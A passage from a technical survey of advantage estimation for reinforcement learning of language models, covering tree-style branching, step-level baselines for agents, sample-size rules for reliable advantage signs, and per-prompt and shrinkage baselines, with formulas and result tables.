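VinePPO and SPO-chain do not train on the continuations they sample. Sampling in a tree makes this possible, because each continuation, together with the text before it, is a complete response.

The simplest tree branches once. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sample several thoughts (passages of reasoning) from the policy, then several answers from each thought. A thought's value is the average reward of its answers, and its advantage depends on how that value compares with the values of the other thoughts. Each answer gets a separate advantage based on its own reward.

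They also explain why sampling more thoughts can't replace sampling more answers. For $G$ thoughts with $K$ answers each, the variance of thought $i$'s estimated advantage approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{K\,\sigma_V^2}$$

as $G$ grows, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the reward among answers to that thought and $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true values among thoughts. More thoughts improve the baseline, but each thought's own value still rests on $K$ answers. The result is a first-order approximation, and it applies to any branching point.

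The table compares three versions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct.

| Thoughts × answers per thought | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 62.5 | 111 |
| 16 × 1 | 65.1 | 225 |
| 4 × 4 | 70.6 | 133 |

The 12 extra answers added only 19% to the time per step, because they reused the thoughts. But with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy on mathematics was 17.5%, 17.9% and 18.1% for the same three versions, so the benefit there was mainly that it took less computation than sampling 16 thoughts. Branching after the thought also helps only if the thought doesn't already contain the final result, because otherwise nearly all of its answers will get the same reward. In the mathematics experiments, the answer part included the working.

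Guo and colleagues use a deeper tree for long solutions. In SPO-tree, the policy generates six opening segments of fixed length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways. This gives $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ complete responses per prompt, compared with eight in their GRPO runs. SPO-tree discards no continuations, and sharing prefixes reduces the number of tokens generated. If segments have 600 tokens and complete responses have 1,800, the tree contains about 155,000 tokens, while 216 separate responses would contain 389,000.

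A segment's value is the average reward of the responses that pass through it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of all six segments with the same parent. An opening segment's value averages 36 rewards, and a middle segment's averages six. A final segment's value is the reward of its one response, so comparing final segments with the same parent works the same way as comparing an ordinary group of six responses. The 36 responses through an opening segment generally give a noisier estimate than 36 independent continuations would, because they share only six middle segments.

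The table shows the percent accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems. During training, responses could be at most 2K tokens long at first, and 4K later.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's gains over GRPO were large only under tight token limits. When the model had room to finish, SPO-tree was less than a point ahead, so it seems to have helped the model reach answers in fewer tokens more than it helped it solve new problems. SPO-tree also used the probability mask and GRPO did not, so it is hard to say how much the tree itself contributed.

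Sampling so many responses to one prompt also leaves room for fewer prompts. Guo and colleagues sampled trees for 16 questions at a time and spread the responses over eight rounds of training, so that each round covered 128 questions, but some responses came from an older version of the policy.

Other tree methods differ in where they branch and what they compare. *TreeRL* (2025) branches at tokens where the policy is uncertain, and compares each step's value with both its parent's value and the success rate of the whole tree. If every parent has the same number of children, the comparison with the parent matches SPO-tree's, because a parent's value is the average of its children's values. The comparison with the whole tree also includes progress made in earlier steps, much as GRPO's shared advantage does.

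*TreeAdv* (2026) keeps the number of complete responses fixed and arranges them into several trees. It reports higher average accuracy with fewer tokens per response, mainly on mathematics with Qwen models.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to agents with a method called Tree-GRPO. Each tree contains few episodes, so its average is an unreliable baseline. The method therefore adds a second advantage computed across all the trees for a prompt. In *SCAD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with Tree-GRPO. With Qwen3-4B and three seeds, Tree-GRPO averaged 40.8% on 11 text-based agent tasks, compared with 36.3% for GRPO.

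### Grouping agent steps that start from the same state

Sampling continuations is especially slow for agents, because each continuation may involve many more turns. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per turn for a 4-billion-parameter model playing games such as 2048. They had a random player finish the games instead, which is fast but estimates a position's value under random play rather than under the policy.

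*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that needs no extra samples. Episodes of the same task often pass through the same state, such as a web page or a room. GiGPO finds these repeated states in an ordinary group of eight episodes and compares the actions the agent took from each one.

For example, an agent on a page of search results clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another episode, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. GiGPO scores each action by the reward that followed, discounted for each turn of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the right item scores 0.95, the wrong item 0.86 and "next page" 0. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a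 positive advantage because its episode succeeded.

GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to the usual episode-level advantage. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). GiGPO's figures are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
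|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

These gains of 9 to 13 points over GRPO are strong evidence for the method, because both methods used the same number of episodes. The extra computation took about half a second in a 363-second training step. Removing either the step-level or the episode-level advantage lowered the success rate.

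GiGPO gives each repeated state its own baseline, but it still scores an action by the single outcome that followed it. The baseline is also slightly biased when an episode visits the same state twice, because the later reward can depend on the earlier action.

GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states appeared at least twice in a group, partly because untrained agents move in loops. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, and exact repeats would be rare in free-form text such as a mathematical solution. Wu, Zhao and colleagues relax this requirement for agents by matching histories that are similar in meaning. They build a tree from completed episodes and, where few episodes share a history, pull that history's baseline toward the average for the whole task. Like GiGPO, this needs no extra episodes, but it assumes that matched histories have about the same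 chance of success.

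## How many continuations a reliable sign requires

### Telling two prefixes apart

A step's estimated advantage is the difference between two averages of $K$ rewards, one from before the step and one from after it. With 0/1 rewards and true values $v_1$ and $v_2$, this difference has variance $[v_1(1-v_1)+v_2(1-v_2)]/K$. Under a normal approximation, its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|v_2-v_1|\,\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{v_1(1-v_1)+v_2(1-v_2)}}\right).$$

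Suppose a step raises the value from 0.55 to 0.60. With eight continuations from each prefix, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, five times the true difference. The estimates put the two prefixes in the right order about 48% of the time, in the wrong order 32% of the time, and tie 20% of the time, so the sign is right about 58% of the time if half of all ties count as correct. Getting the sign right 95% of the time takes about 530 continuations from each prefix.

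Solving for $K$ gives the general rule

$$K \approx \frac{z^2\,[v_1(1-v_1)+v_2(1-v_2)]}{(v_2-v_1)^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% reliability. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the cost. The table applies the rule to pairs of values centred on 0.5.

| Gap in value | Right sign, K = 8 | Right sign, K = 64 | K needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
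| 0.02 | 53% | 59% | 3,400 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 71% | 540 |
| 0.10 | 66% | 87% | 134 |
| 0.20 | 79% | 99% | 33 |
| 0.40 | 96% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Values close to 0 or 1 are easier to tell apart because their rewards vary less. Fifty-nine continuations from each prefix are enough to distinguish a value of 0.95 from a value of 1, because the better prefix never fails and the other has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

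For the four-step response about two numbers with sum 20 and difference 6, the table gives the probability that eight continuations produce the right sign for each of the first three steps.

| Step | Value before and after | GRPO's shared advantage | Eight continuations per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 60% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 80% | 81% |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.80 to 0.10 | 90% | over 99% |

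Sampling identifies the mistake almost every time but barely improves the signs of the two good steps. The shared advantage often has the right sign for those steps, partly because the response was likely to succeed at that point. If a step lowered the value from 0.80 to 0.75, the shared advantage would have the right sign only 25% of the time, compared with 59% for eight continuations.

Counting signs also understates the benefit of sampling. For the first step, the mean squared error is 0.24 for the shared advantage and 0.06 for the estimate from eight continuations.

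### Eight prefixes at once

Teng and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem. They cut eight responses to the same prompt at the same token, sampled continuations from each prefix, and standardised the eight averages within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. In a simulation, they counted a result as correct only if all eight advantages had the right sign. When the prefixes had similar values, all eight signs were right less than half the time, even with 512 continuations per prefix. This standard is demanding, since if each sign is independently right 91% of the time, all eight are right only 47% of the time.

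They also examined real responses token by token. Near the start of a response, every prefix has a value close to the policy's success rate on the prompt, so there is hardly any gap to detect. In mixed groups with $K = 8$, the signs for early tokens were often right less than 50% of the time, and accuracy was lowest in groups with about as many correct as incorrect responses. Near the end, the prefix almost determines the outcome, so both sampling and the shared outcome are accurate. Signs were reliable throughout only in groups that were all correct or all incorrect, which provide no training signal.

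Teng and colleagues conclude that sampling eight continuations per token gives less accurate advantages than GRPO's shared outcome. Sampling was consistently more accurate with 512 or more continuations, and at 8,192 nearly every advantage had the correct sign. This comparison covers the accuracy of the advantages, not the results of training with them.

The result at $K = 8$ is odd, because the shared outcome is itself one continuation of each prefix, and over many responses an average of eight should track a prefix's value better than one does. Teng and colleagues illustrate their finding with example groups. Within a group, the shared outcome gives each response the same sign at every token, so it can be right for long stretches by luck. An accuracy below 50% also points to ties or too few examples, since noise alone should do about as well as guessing. The measurements are good evidence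 that eight continuations are unreliable early in a response, but they only weakly suggest that eight are worse than one.

### A more favourable measurement

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ForkGRPO*, report much better agreement for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. These models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, but the training method makes this one write from left to right, so it has ordinary prefixes. ForkGRPO takes one response to each prompt and picks three branching points in the response's first 128 tokens, preferring the starts of sentences where the model is uncertain. It then samples eight continuations from each point.

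One experiment on GSM8K tested how many continuations the method needs by comparing value estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 32 continuations. Rewards were +1 and −1, so an error of 0.2 in value is an error of 0.1 in success rate.

| K | Step has the same sign as with 32 continuations | Average error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.07 |
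| 16 | 95% | 0.06 |

The size of the gaps probably explains most of the difference from Teng and colleagues' result. If the policy had an even chance of success from a prefix, eight continuations would give an average error of about 0.28, four times the reported figure. From most prefixes, the policy must therefore have almost always succeeded or almost always failed. This is plausible for grade-school problems, which the model usually solves. Each segment is also dozens of tokens long, so it is more likely to change the value than a single token is.

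The test is also easier to pass. Its reference uses 32 continuations, which are too few to determine the sign of a small gap, whereas Teng and colleagues used up to 8,192. The smaller samples seem to come from the same 32 continuations, so at $K = 16$ half of the reference would be in the sample it is meant to check. The test also counts two differences of exactly zero as agreement, and these are common when nearly every continuation succeeds. The error falls by a factor of three between $K = 4$ and $K = 8$, although doubling the sample should reduce it by only about a third. The overall trend is believable, but the true accuracy of the signs is probably below 92%.

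Jia and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain when sampling is worthwhile. A shared advantage can't match segments whose true advantages differ, however many responses go into it. Let $h$ be the average variance of the true advantages among the segments of a response. With 0/1 rewards, sampled advantages have a lower mean squared error than any shared one if

$$K > \frac{1}{2h}.$$

In the four-step example, the true advantages were +0.10, +0.20, −0.70 and −0.10, with a variance of 0.12. If all responses had similar advantages, five continuations per prefix would be enough. If instead each step raised or lowered the value by 0.05, $h$ would be 0.0025 and the guarantee would require more than 200 continuations per prefix. The theorem concerns how well an advantage describes each segment and does not guarantee that training improves.

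ForkGRPO shrinks uncertain differences instead of sampling until they are reliable. It multiplies each estimated difference $\Delta$ by $\Delta^2/(\Delta^2 + u)$, where $u$ is an upper bound on the sampling variance. With eight continuations, a difference of one success keeps about 20% of its size, while a difference of five successes keeps 86%. Shrinking introduces some bias and cannot correct a wrong sign, but it limits its effect.

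### Why training can tolerate wrong signs

VinePPO improved on GRPO with only nine continuations per step, far fewer than the rule above requires for small gaps. This result is compatible with the rule because errors that average to zero partly cancel over many updates, as they do for whole responses, so the noise in the total is what matters. Near a value of 0.5, the difference between two averages of eight rewards has a quarter of the variance of a single outcome, even when the sign of that difference is little better than a guess.

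VinePPO also uses the plain difference between two value estimates, so a step that does not change the value usually gets a small advantage. Teng and colleagues instead standardise the estimates within a group of prefixes. If all eight prefixes have a value of 0.5, their estimates from eight continuations each differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these chance differences as large as the differences at a decisive token.

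The values in VinePPO's experiments also tended to lie near 0 or 1, where nine continuations give a fairly accurate estimate. Nine should give less accurate estimates on harder problems with many small steps.

Jia and colleagues tested the trade-off between more branching points and more continuations per point. For each version, they started from the same trained model, scored 32 responses per prompt, and made ten further updates. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, with standard deviations over five seeds.

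| Branching points after the prompt | Continuations per point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 89.1 ± 0.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 90.3 ± 0.1 |
| 7 | 4 | 89.9 ± 0.1 |

Even four continuations per point did better than using the whole budget at the prompt. However, ForkGRPO also trains on the continuations, comparing those that share a prefix. With three branching points, training on these comparisons alone reached 89.7% accuracy, and adding the segment advantages raised it to 90.3%. So nearly half of the gain over sampling only at the prompt would remain without estimating each segment's contribution. The differences are small, and ten updates are weak evidence about a full training run.

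### A single branching point

Teng and colleagues respond to the unreliability of token-level estimates by branching only once per prompt. Their method, SKPO, has five stages:

1. The policy starts eight responses and pauses them at the same position, chosen at random between a sixth and a half of the usual response length for that prompt.
2. The program keeps the opening whose average log-probability is closest to the median and discards the other seven.
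3. It adds the original problem again after this opening, and the policy writes eight answers from there.
4. The opening's advantage is the average reward of the eight answers minus a running average of earlier rewards for the same prompt.
5. Each answer gets an ordinary group-relative advantage.

Repeating the problem lets the policy ignore a bad opening. Before this training, models that continued directly from long openings gave fewer distinct answers, and more groups had identical rewards. Repeating the problem largely prevented both. But the average reward then measures how useful the opening is as a hint, which may differ from its value as the start of a solution. SKPO takes about as long per step as GRPO, but only with a modified generation program that can switch all eight responses to the chosen opening.

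Teng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks for SKPO, four altered versions of it, and three other methods. CISPO changes how clipping works.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SKPO | 48.7 |
| Opening rewarded by one complete response instead of eight answers | 46.6 |
| Problem not repeated | 44.5 |
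| Pause alternates between a sixth and a half | 40.1 |
| Opening with the highest or lowest log-probability | 38.4 |
| CISPO | 47.0 |
| DAPO | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 34.3 |

The average over eight answers contributes only 2.1 points, less than any of the other three choices. Without it, SKPO would still beat GRPO by 12 points, so better credit for the opening can't explain most of that lead. The GRPO run was also weak, reaching 63.8% on MATH, while the GRPO run by Yu and colleagues with the same model reached 76.5% after training on different data. SKPO's 1.7-point lead over CISPO is a fairer measure of what the method adds. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SKPO averaged 24.1% on a wider set of benchmarks, compared with 22.7% for DAPO, the next best.

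In a separate test, Teng and colleagues took correct responses from models trained with SKPO, CISPO and DAPO, and had GPT-5-nano finish them from many intermediate points. GPT-5-nano succeeded more often with SKPO's responses when it started between 20% and 50% of the way through. They again used eight continuations per point, which is enough here because the comparison averages over many responses.

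### Early decisions in long responses

Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, calculates how the cost of sampling grows with the length of a task. The model is a chain of decisions in which the policy gets each one right with probability $a$, and a single wrong decision makes the final reward 0. After a right decision with $m$ more to come, the chance of success is $P = a^m$. The decision's advantage is $(1-a)P$, while the reward of one continuation has variance $P(1-P)$. For the signal to equal the noise, the number of continuations must be

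$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-a)^2\,P}.$$

If the policy gets 90% of decisions right, the signal equals the noise at about 190 continuations with ten decisions to come, 720 with twenty and 6,700 with forty. For long chains, this number grows exponentially with the number of later decisions. Even with that many continuations, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Getting the sign right 95% of the time takes 2.7 times as many, or nearly 2,000 with twenty decisions to come. The formula also assumes that the value before the decision is known exactly.

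Branching saves the policy from generating the start of the response again, but it still requires many continuations because each one succeeds only if every later decision is right. A wrong decision takes few continuations to evaluate in this model because every continuation from it fails.

A mistake does not always ruin a real response, because the policy can correct it later. Training also usually concentrates on prompts that the policy solves reasonably often. If the chance of success after the decision stays at 50% as the chain gets longer, each later decision must be more likely to be correct, and the number of continuations needed grows with the square of the chain's length. That number is about 860 for twenty later decisions and 3,400 for forty. Keeping prompts at medium difficulty therefore prevents exponential growth, but early decisions still require many continuations.

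Li argues that a critic could avoid the need for so many continuations by learning from the predicted value at the next decision. In the chain, $\log V$ changes by only $\log a$ from one decision to the next, so the critic can learn it in small steps. But its errors must be small relative to the value. With twenty decisions left, a right decision has an advantage of only 0.012, which a critic with an error of 0.02 could not detect.

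### Measured reliability in teams of agents

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how the signal changes in teams of language models that pass messages to one another. Its method, C3, treats each message as one decision. It returns to a recorded point in a run, samples several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each. The estimated advantage of an alternative is its average reward minus the average reward of the others. The estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results and the contents of any memory.

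If there are $n$ alternatives with $K$ continuations each, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message, the sampling noise in each advantage has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

The factor $n/(n-1)$ accounts for the noise that a leave-one-out baseline adds, as it does in an ordinary group of responses. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. In six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted amount.

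At the opening message of each workflow, Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives with four continuations each, then split each alternative's continuations into two halves. They calculated the rank correlation between the advantages from the two halves, which is 1 if both halves rank the alternatives identically and about 0 if the rankings are random.

| Workflow | Decision points | Split-half reliability |
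|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 |
| Four-turn workflow | 4 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and integrator | 4 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the ranking of opening messages was essentially random. The variance of the alternatives' true values was only 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain, and the noise was roughly twice as large. By the same formula, the ten-agent chain would need about 110 continuations per alternative in each half to rank the messages as reliably as two per half do in the two-agent chain.

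Reliability depends on more than length, since the four-turn workflow did much better than the three-agent chain. It also depends on how much the opening message affects the answer. The first agent in the ten-agent chain is a reader, whose message may make little difference. The figures exclude groups in which at least one half gave no ranking because all its alternatives tied. There were 154 to 337 such groups out of 500 in each workflow, so a typical group provided even less information than the table suggests.

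When messages matter more, a few continuations can rank them nearly as reliably as 16. In the two-agent chain, rankings from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh ones, while two independent sets of 16 correlated at only 0.73. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on C3's own samples.

Chen and colleagues then trained this team with two alternative plans per problem and four solutions per plan. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same score for each run. Both figures are averages over five seeds, but the test had a 512-token limit, which favours short answers. With a 2,048-token limit, C3 improved the average on four benchmarks by 2.3 points over the starting model, and a method with a critic improved it by 1.2 points.

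### Choosing where to branch

If reliable estimates are expensive, a developer can save by sampling only where a decision matters. Li shows how to rule out many positions without sampling. With 0/1 rewards, the variance that the choice of next token adds to the value is at most

$$1 - \sum_b \pi(b)^2,$$

where $\pi(b)$ is the probability of token $b$. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the variance is at most 0.02. This supports the choice in SPO-chain to ignore tokens that the policy was nearly certain of. The reverse does not hold, because the policy may be undecided between two phrasings of the same idea. A rare token can also be much better than the usual one, but the policy must sample it before training can reinforce it, which takes 100 attempts on average if its probability is 1%.

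Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, calculate what a developer would gain by knowing which states to return to. They analyse a classical algorithm that estimates advantages at sampled states and then moves the policy cautiously toward the best actions. A state is improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least $\tau$, and $f$ is the share of visited states that are improvable.

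| | Samples needed, in proportion to | Guaranteed improvement per update, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | $1/(\tau^2 f^2)$ | $\tau^2 f^2$ |
| Improvable states only | $1/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 f/2$ |

The factor $1/\tau^2$ follows the inverse-square rule and remains even when the algorithm knows where to branch. The algorithm saves samples by not diluting the signal with states where little improvement is possible. If one state in ten is improvable, it needs one hundredth as many samples, and its guaranteed improvement is five times as large. It must also check about ten states to find each improvable one, although the analysis assumes that a check takes much less computation than a continuation. Both sample bounds grow with the number of possible actions and the square of the number of steps, so they are useful for comparing the two strategies but not for choosing $K$.

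Samanta and colleagues have the policy write its reasoning in numbered thoughts. When a response fails, the policy rereads it and identifies the first wrong thought, and the program samples four continuations from just before that thought. A group-relative advantage then applies only to the new tokens. Each prompt also gets four ordinary responses. The comparison method returns to a random thought rather than the one the policy identified.

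Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were trained on 400 olympiad problems. Returning to the identified mistake gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for the Qwen model and 6 of 10 for OLMo, while returning to a random thought did about as well as GRPO overall. But the Qwen model did not improve on new olympiad problems, where it scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after training with returns to the mistake. Its largest gains were on science questions, where scores varied widely between seeds. Its physics score was 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. A coding experiment was more encouraging, because returning to the mistake reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random returns. That experiment used the same problems for training and testing, with separate unit tests.

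The policy was only moderately good at finding its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the chosen points in the coding experiment came at or before the real error. From those points, at least one of the four continuations was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the prefix already contained the error. Some of this difference may arise because the policy is better at finding its mistakes on problems it is also more likely to solve.

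## Baselines from past rewards, other prompts and model activations

A prompt's expected reward can be estimated from the policy's earlier attempts at the prompt, its results on other prompts and its activations, as well as from a group of responses. If this other evidence gives a good enough baseline, a developer needs only one response per prompt and can fill the batch with different prompts, which keeps prompt noise as low as possible. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* measured a larger penalty for repeating prompts when the batch mixed several domains than when it contained only mathematics.

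The baseline doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, and the size of a response's score is unrelated to its reward. On a prompt with success rate $p$, the response's gradient noise, relative to the noise with a perfect baseline, is then

$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}(b-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

A leave-one-out average over eight responses gives 1.14. Another baseline matches this if its typical error is 0.19 on a prompt with a 50% success rate, or 0.08 on one with a 5% success rate.

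### One average for the whole batch

The simplest method subtracts the batch's average reward from every reward. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes REINFORCE++ this way, with one response per prompt. If half the responses in a batch are correct, every correct response gets +0.5 and every incorrect one −0.5, however hard the prompt was.

A baseline of 0.5 is ideal for a prompt with a 50% success rate. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, an incorrect response should get an advantage of −0.05 but gets −0.5, a penalty ten times too large. The gradient is still right on average, but much noisier, as the table shows.

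| Success rate | No baseline | Batch average of 0.5 | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 5.26 | 1.14 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 5.26 | 1.14 |

On hard prompts, using the batch average as a baseline is worse than using no baseline. Its mean squared error roughly equals the variance of the success rates in the batch, so it works best when the prompts are similarly difficult. Gong and colleagues confirmed this on batches of 64 prompts, where the error nearly doubled as the standard deviation of the success rates rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

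### A running estimate for each prompt

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give each prompt its own baseline by remembering its past rewards. (SKPO, by Teng and colleagues, takes its baseline for openings from the same kind of estimate, while HA-DW keeps a single estimate for the whole policy.) For each prompt, the program stores a discounted count of successes $\alpha$ and of failures $\beta$. After a new reward $r$ of 0 or 1, it updates them:

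$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$ discounts old rewards. The KL divergence $D$ measures how far the policy has moved since it last answered this prompt, and the constant $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which an old reward's weight halves. Xu and Ding keep $\rho$ between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of 8 to 25 rewards. The advantage is $r - \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the value before the update, so it doesn't depend on the new response.

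Suppose the initial policy solved a prompt in two of eight attempts, so $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 6$ and $\hat v = 0.25$. A correct response gets an advantage of +0.75. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.34. If the program had already built up its longest memory, the same success would raise the estimate only to 0.28.

If the success rate stays constant, the shortest memory is as accurate as an average of 15 fresh rewards, and the longest as an average of 49. The method fails when the success rate changes faster than the estimate adjusts. After a sudden change, half the error remains after about 5 visits to the prompt with the shortest memory and 17 with the longest. With 16,000 prompts and 2,048 per step, these take about 40 and 130 steps, respectively. If the estimate is still 0.25 when the true rate is 0.60, the noise multiplier is 1.51, well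 above that of a group of eight. The adaptive factor helps only partly, because $D$ measures how much the policy's text has changed, which may be only weakly related to its success on that prompt.

Xu and Ding also subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. If all the estimates lag by the same amount, the subtraction removes that error.

The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Each step used 2,048 responses. The method sampled one per prompt, while GRPO sampled eight for each of 256 prompts. The table gives averages over five competition benchmarks, in percent.

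| Method | Single attempts | Majority vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GRPO | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| Single-stream policy optimization | 56.0 | 63.8 |

The main reported gain, 3.4 points, is for majority voting. On single attempts, which are what training rewards, the two methods were almost equal. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the single-stream run chose prompts differently. It sampled each prompt in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, so a prompt with a 50% success rate came up about twice as often as one with a 5% success rate.

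An ablation with smaller batches gives better evidence for the running estimate, since removing it caused a large drop in performance on AIME 2025. Xu and Ding call this version "no baseline", but it still subtracted the average reward of the batch, so the test shows that a per-prompt estimate works better than a batch average. Starting without the eight initial attempts made early training unstable and led to a worse final result. For 16,000 prompts, those attempts require as many responses as 62 training steps, although later runs from the same model can reuse them.

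Xu and Ding overstate the method's benefit in two of their arguments. They estimate that GRPO's gradient has nearly twice the variance at a success rate of 10%, mainly because zero-variance groups are wasted. With centred advantages, the variance multiplier is 1.14, which already includes those groups. In a simulation of agents whose episodes vary in length, they also find that a batch is ready 4.35 times sooner if the program starts 48 independent episodes and keeps the first 24 to finish. This biases the batch toward tasks and strategies that finish quickly, which the simulation doesn't account for.

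### Shrinking a group's average

A developer who keeps the group can still improve its average by combining it with a wider average. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from empirical Bayes statistics, which uses data from many similar problems to form a prior for each one.

Let $\mu$ be the average success rate over all prompts, $\tau^2$ the variance of success rates between prompts, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of rewards within a prompt. The baseline is $(1-w)\,\hat p + w\,\mu$. Its error has two independent parts, sampling noise in $\hat p$ and the prompt's distance from $\mu$, so its mean squared error is

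$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{G} + w^2\,\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\,\tau^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma^2/G$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/G}{\sigma^2/G + \tau^2}.$$

The weight on $\mu$ increases as the group average gets noisier and as the prompts get more alike. At this $w$, the error is $(1-w)\,\sigma^2/G$, so shrinkage removes a fraction $w$ of the group average's error. The table uses $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 0.15$ and $\tau^2 = 0.10$.

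| Group size | Weight $w$ | Baseline, a quarter correct | Baseline, none correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.045 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In an all-wrong group of four, each response now gets −0.14 instead of 0. Han and colleagues consider this a learning signal that GRPO lacks. But a wider average is still a baseline, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient. Changes in the advantages of other groups offset the extra penalties in all-wrong groups.

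The formula minimises the average error over prompts, but it can do badly on prompts with extreme success rates. For a prompt with a 2% success rate, the baseline at $G = 4$ averages 0.15, and its mean squared error is four times that of the plain group average. Rewards on such a prompt hardly vary, so its group average needs much less shrinkage than the formula applies.

Han and colleagues' algorithm differs from this derivation in two ways. First, it calculates $\sigma^2$ from all rewards pooled together, which includes the differences between prompts, and $\tau^2$ from the group averages, which includes sampling noise. These two errors partly cancel, and in the example the weight at $G = 4$ becomes 0.31 instead of 0.27. The second difference matters more. The algorithm takes $\mu$ from the whole training history but then subtracts the batch's average advantage, which cancels $\mu$ exactly.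 The effective baseline is therefore $(1-w)\,\hat p$ plus $w$ times the average reward of the current batch, and the training history affects only $w$.

This would explain why the method did best when each stretch of training covered one topic, since a batch of geometry problems gives a more relevant average than a mixed batch does. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the training data ordered by topic.

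| Group size | GRPO | EBPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| 32 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

EBPO's lead over GRPO disappears at a group size of 32, as the formula predicts, but its lead in small groups is too large to come from a better baseline alone. In the example above, ideal shrinkage of a leave-one-out average would cut gradient noise by about 8% at $G = 4$, 2% at $G = 8$ and 0.1% at $G = 32$. A 2% cut is unlikely to produce an 11-point lead. GRPO also did worse with groups of eight than with groups of four, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs. Another possible cause of the lead is that EBPO scales advantages over the batch instead of within each group.

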